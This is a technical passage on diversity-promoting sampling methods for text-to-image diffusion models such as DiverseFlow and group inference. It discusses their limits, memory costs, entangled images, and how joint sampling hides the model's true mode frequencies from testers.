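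Another advantage of group inference, which the scores don't capture, is that it selects images without steering the sampler, so every image it returns is one the ordinary sampler could have produced. This also makes its chance of finding a rare mode easy to calculate. A mode with 2% weight has a 73% chance of appearing among 64 candidates, compared with 8% among four independent draws. Whether the mode survives selection depends on whether its extracted features differ from those of the other candidates.

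### What a push cannot bring out

No sampling method can produce a mode that the network never learned. DiverseFlow produced a coin for the prompt "a mint" with Stable Diffusion 1.5 but never with Stable Diffusion 3. As with the computer mouse, this failure doesn't prove that Stable Diffusion 3 lacks the mode.

Pushing for variety can also produce the wrong kind, because the scores rise with any difference that the feature extractor detects. In Harrington and colleagues' supplement, a search that maximised differences in colour favoured plain backgrounds in different colours. Maximising DreamSim distance sometimes just blurred one of the images. Maximising LPIPS, another measure of visual difference, failed to restore a surfboard that the prompt specified but the first images lacked.

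Entangled images, which mix two meanings of a prompt, are a related problem. The coin with a deer's head for "A buck" raises the score because it differs from the three deer in its batch. Morshed and Boddeti attribute the mixing to the model, but they didn't count mixed images with and without joint sampling. Joint sampling could also cause some of the mixing by pushing images away from one meaning but only halfway to another.

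Memory limits the batch size. To calculate the push, DiverseFlow has to trace changes back through both the feature extractor and the network that decodes the image, which restricted Morshed and Boddeti to four images at a time. They propose finishing four images, keeping their features, and making the next four repel both the finished images and one another. The table L grows, but the program still adjusts only four images at a time. Later images then depend on earlier ones, so the order of generation matters. Feature self-guidance avoids most of this memory use, and Bhat and colleagues ran it on batches of up to 128 images.

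### A varied batch hides the model's own frequencies

Corso and colleagues measured how much a preference for varied batches can change the mode weights. Their seven-mode target had one mode at 40% and six at 10% each. They drew 50,000 independent batches of ten points and reweighted them to favour varied batches.

| | Share of the common mode | Modes seen in ten draws |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 40% | 4.9 |
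| Varied batches favoured | 13% | 5.9 |
| Varied batches favoured, with correction | about 40% | 5.3 |

The most common mode fell to slightly below an equal share of 14%. Someone who saw only the varied batches would not know that this mode was four times as likely as any other.

The correction in the last row is a learned function that gives more weight to points in the common mode and less to the others. It restored the original shares but lost more than half of the gain in modes. This kind of loss is avoidable here, since a batch with four points in the common mode and one in each of the others would have exactly the right shares and show all seven modes. That works only because every mode has a large enough share to appear once per batch. Vinograd and colleagues mention another kind of correction, which weights each image to undo the bias but requires training an additional model.

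Joint sampling hides how often the model produces each mode, which matters little to a user choosing a picture but a great deal to someone testing the model. If a jointly drawn batch for "a farmer" shows two men and two women, the model itself might draw women half the time or one time in a hundred. Recall and Coverage have the same problem when computed on jointly drawn images, because they measure the model and the sampling method together. DiverseFlow's recall of 0.38 at guidance strength 4 is for that combination, while the model's own recall at that setting is 0.26.

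Testers can still use joint sampling to discover modes that nobody thought to look for. If it produces an image of an athlete, for example, they can count such images in a few hundred independent draws at the same settings to estimate how often the model produces one without joint sampling.
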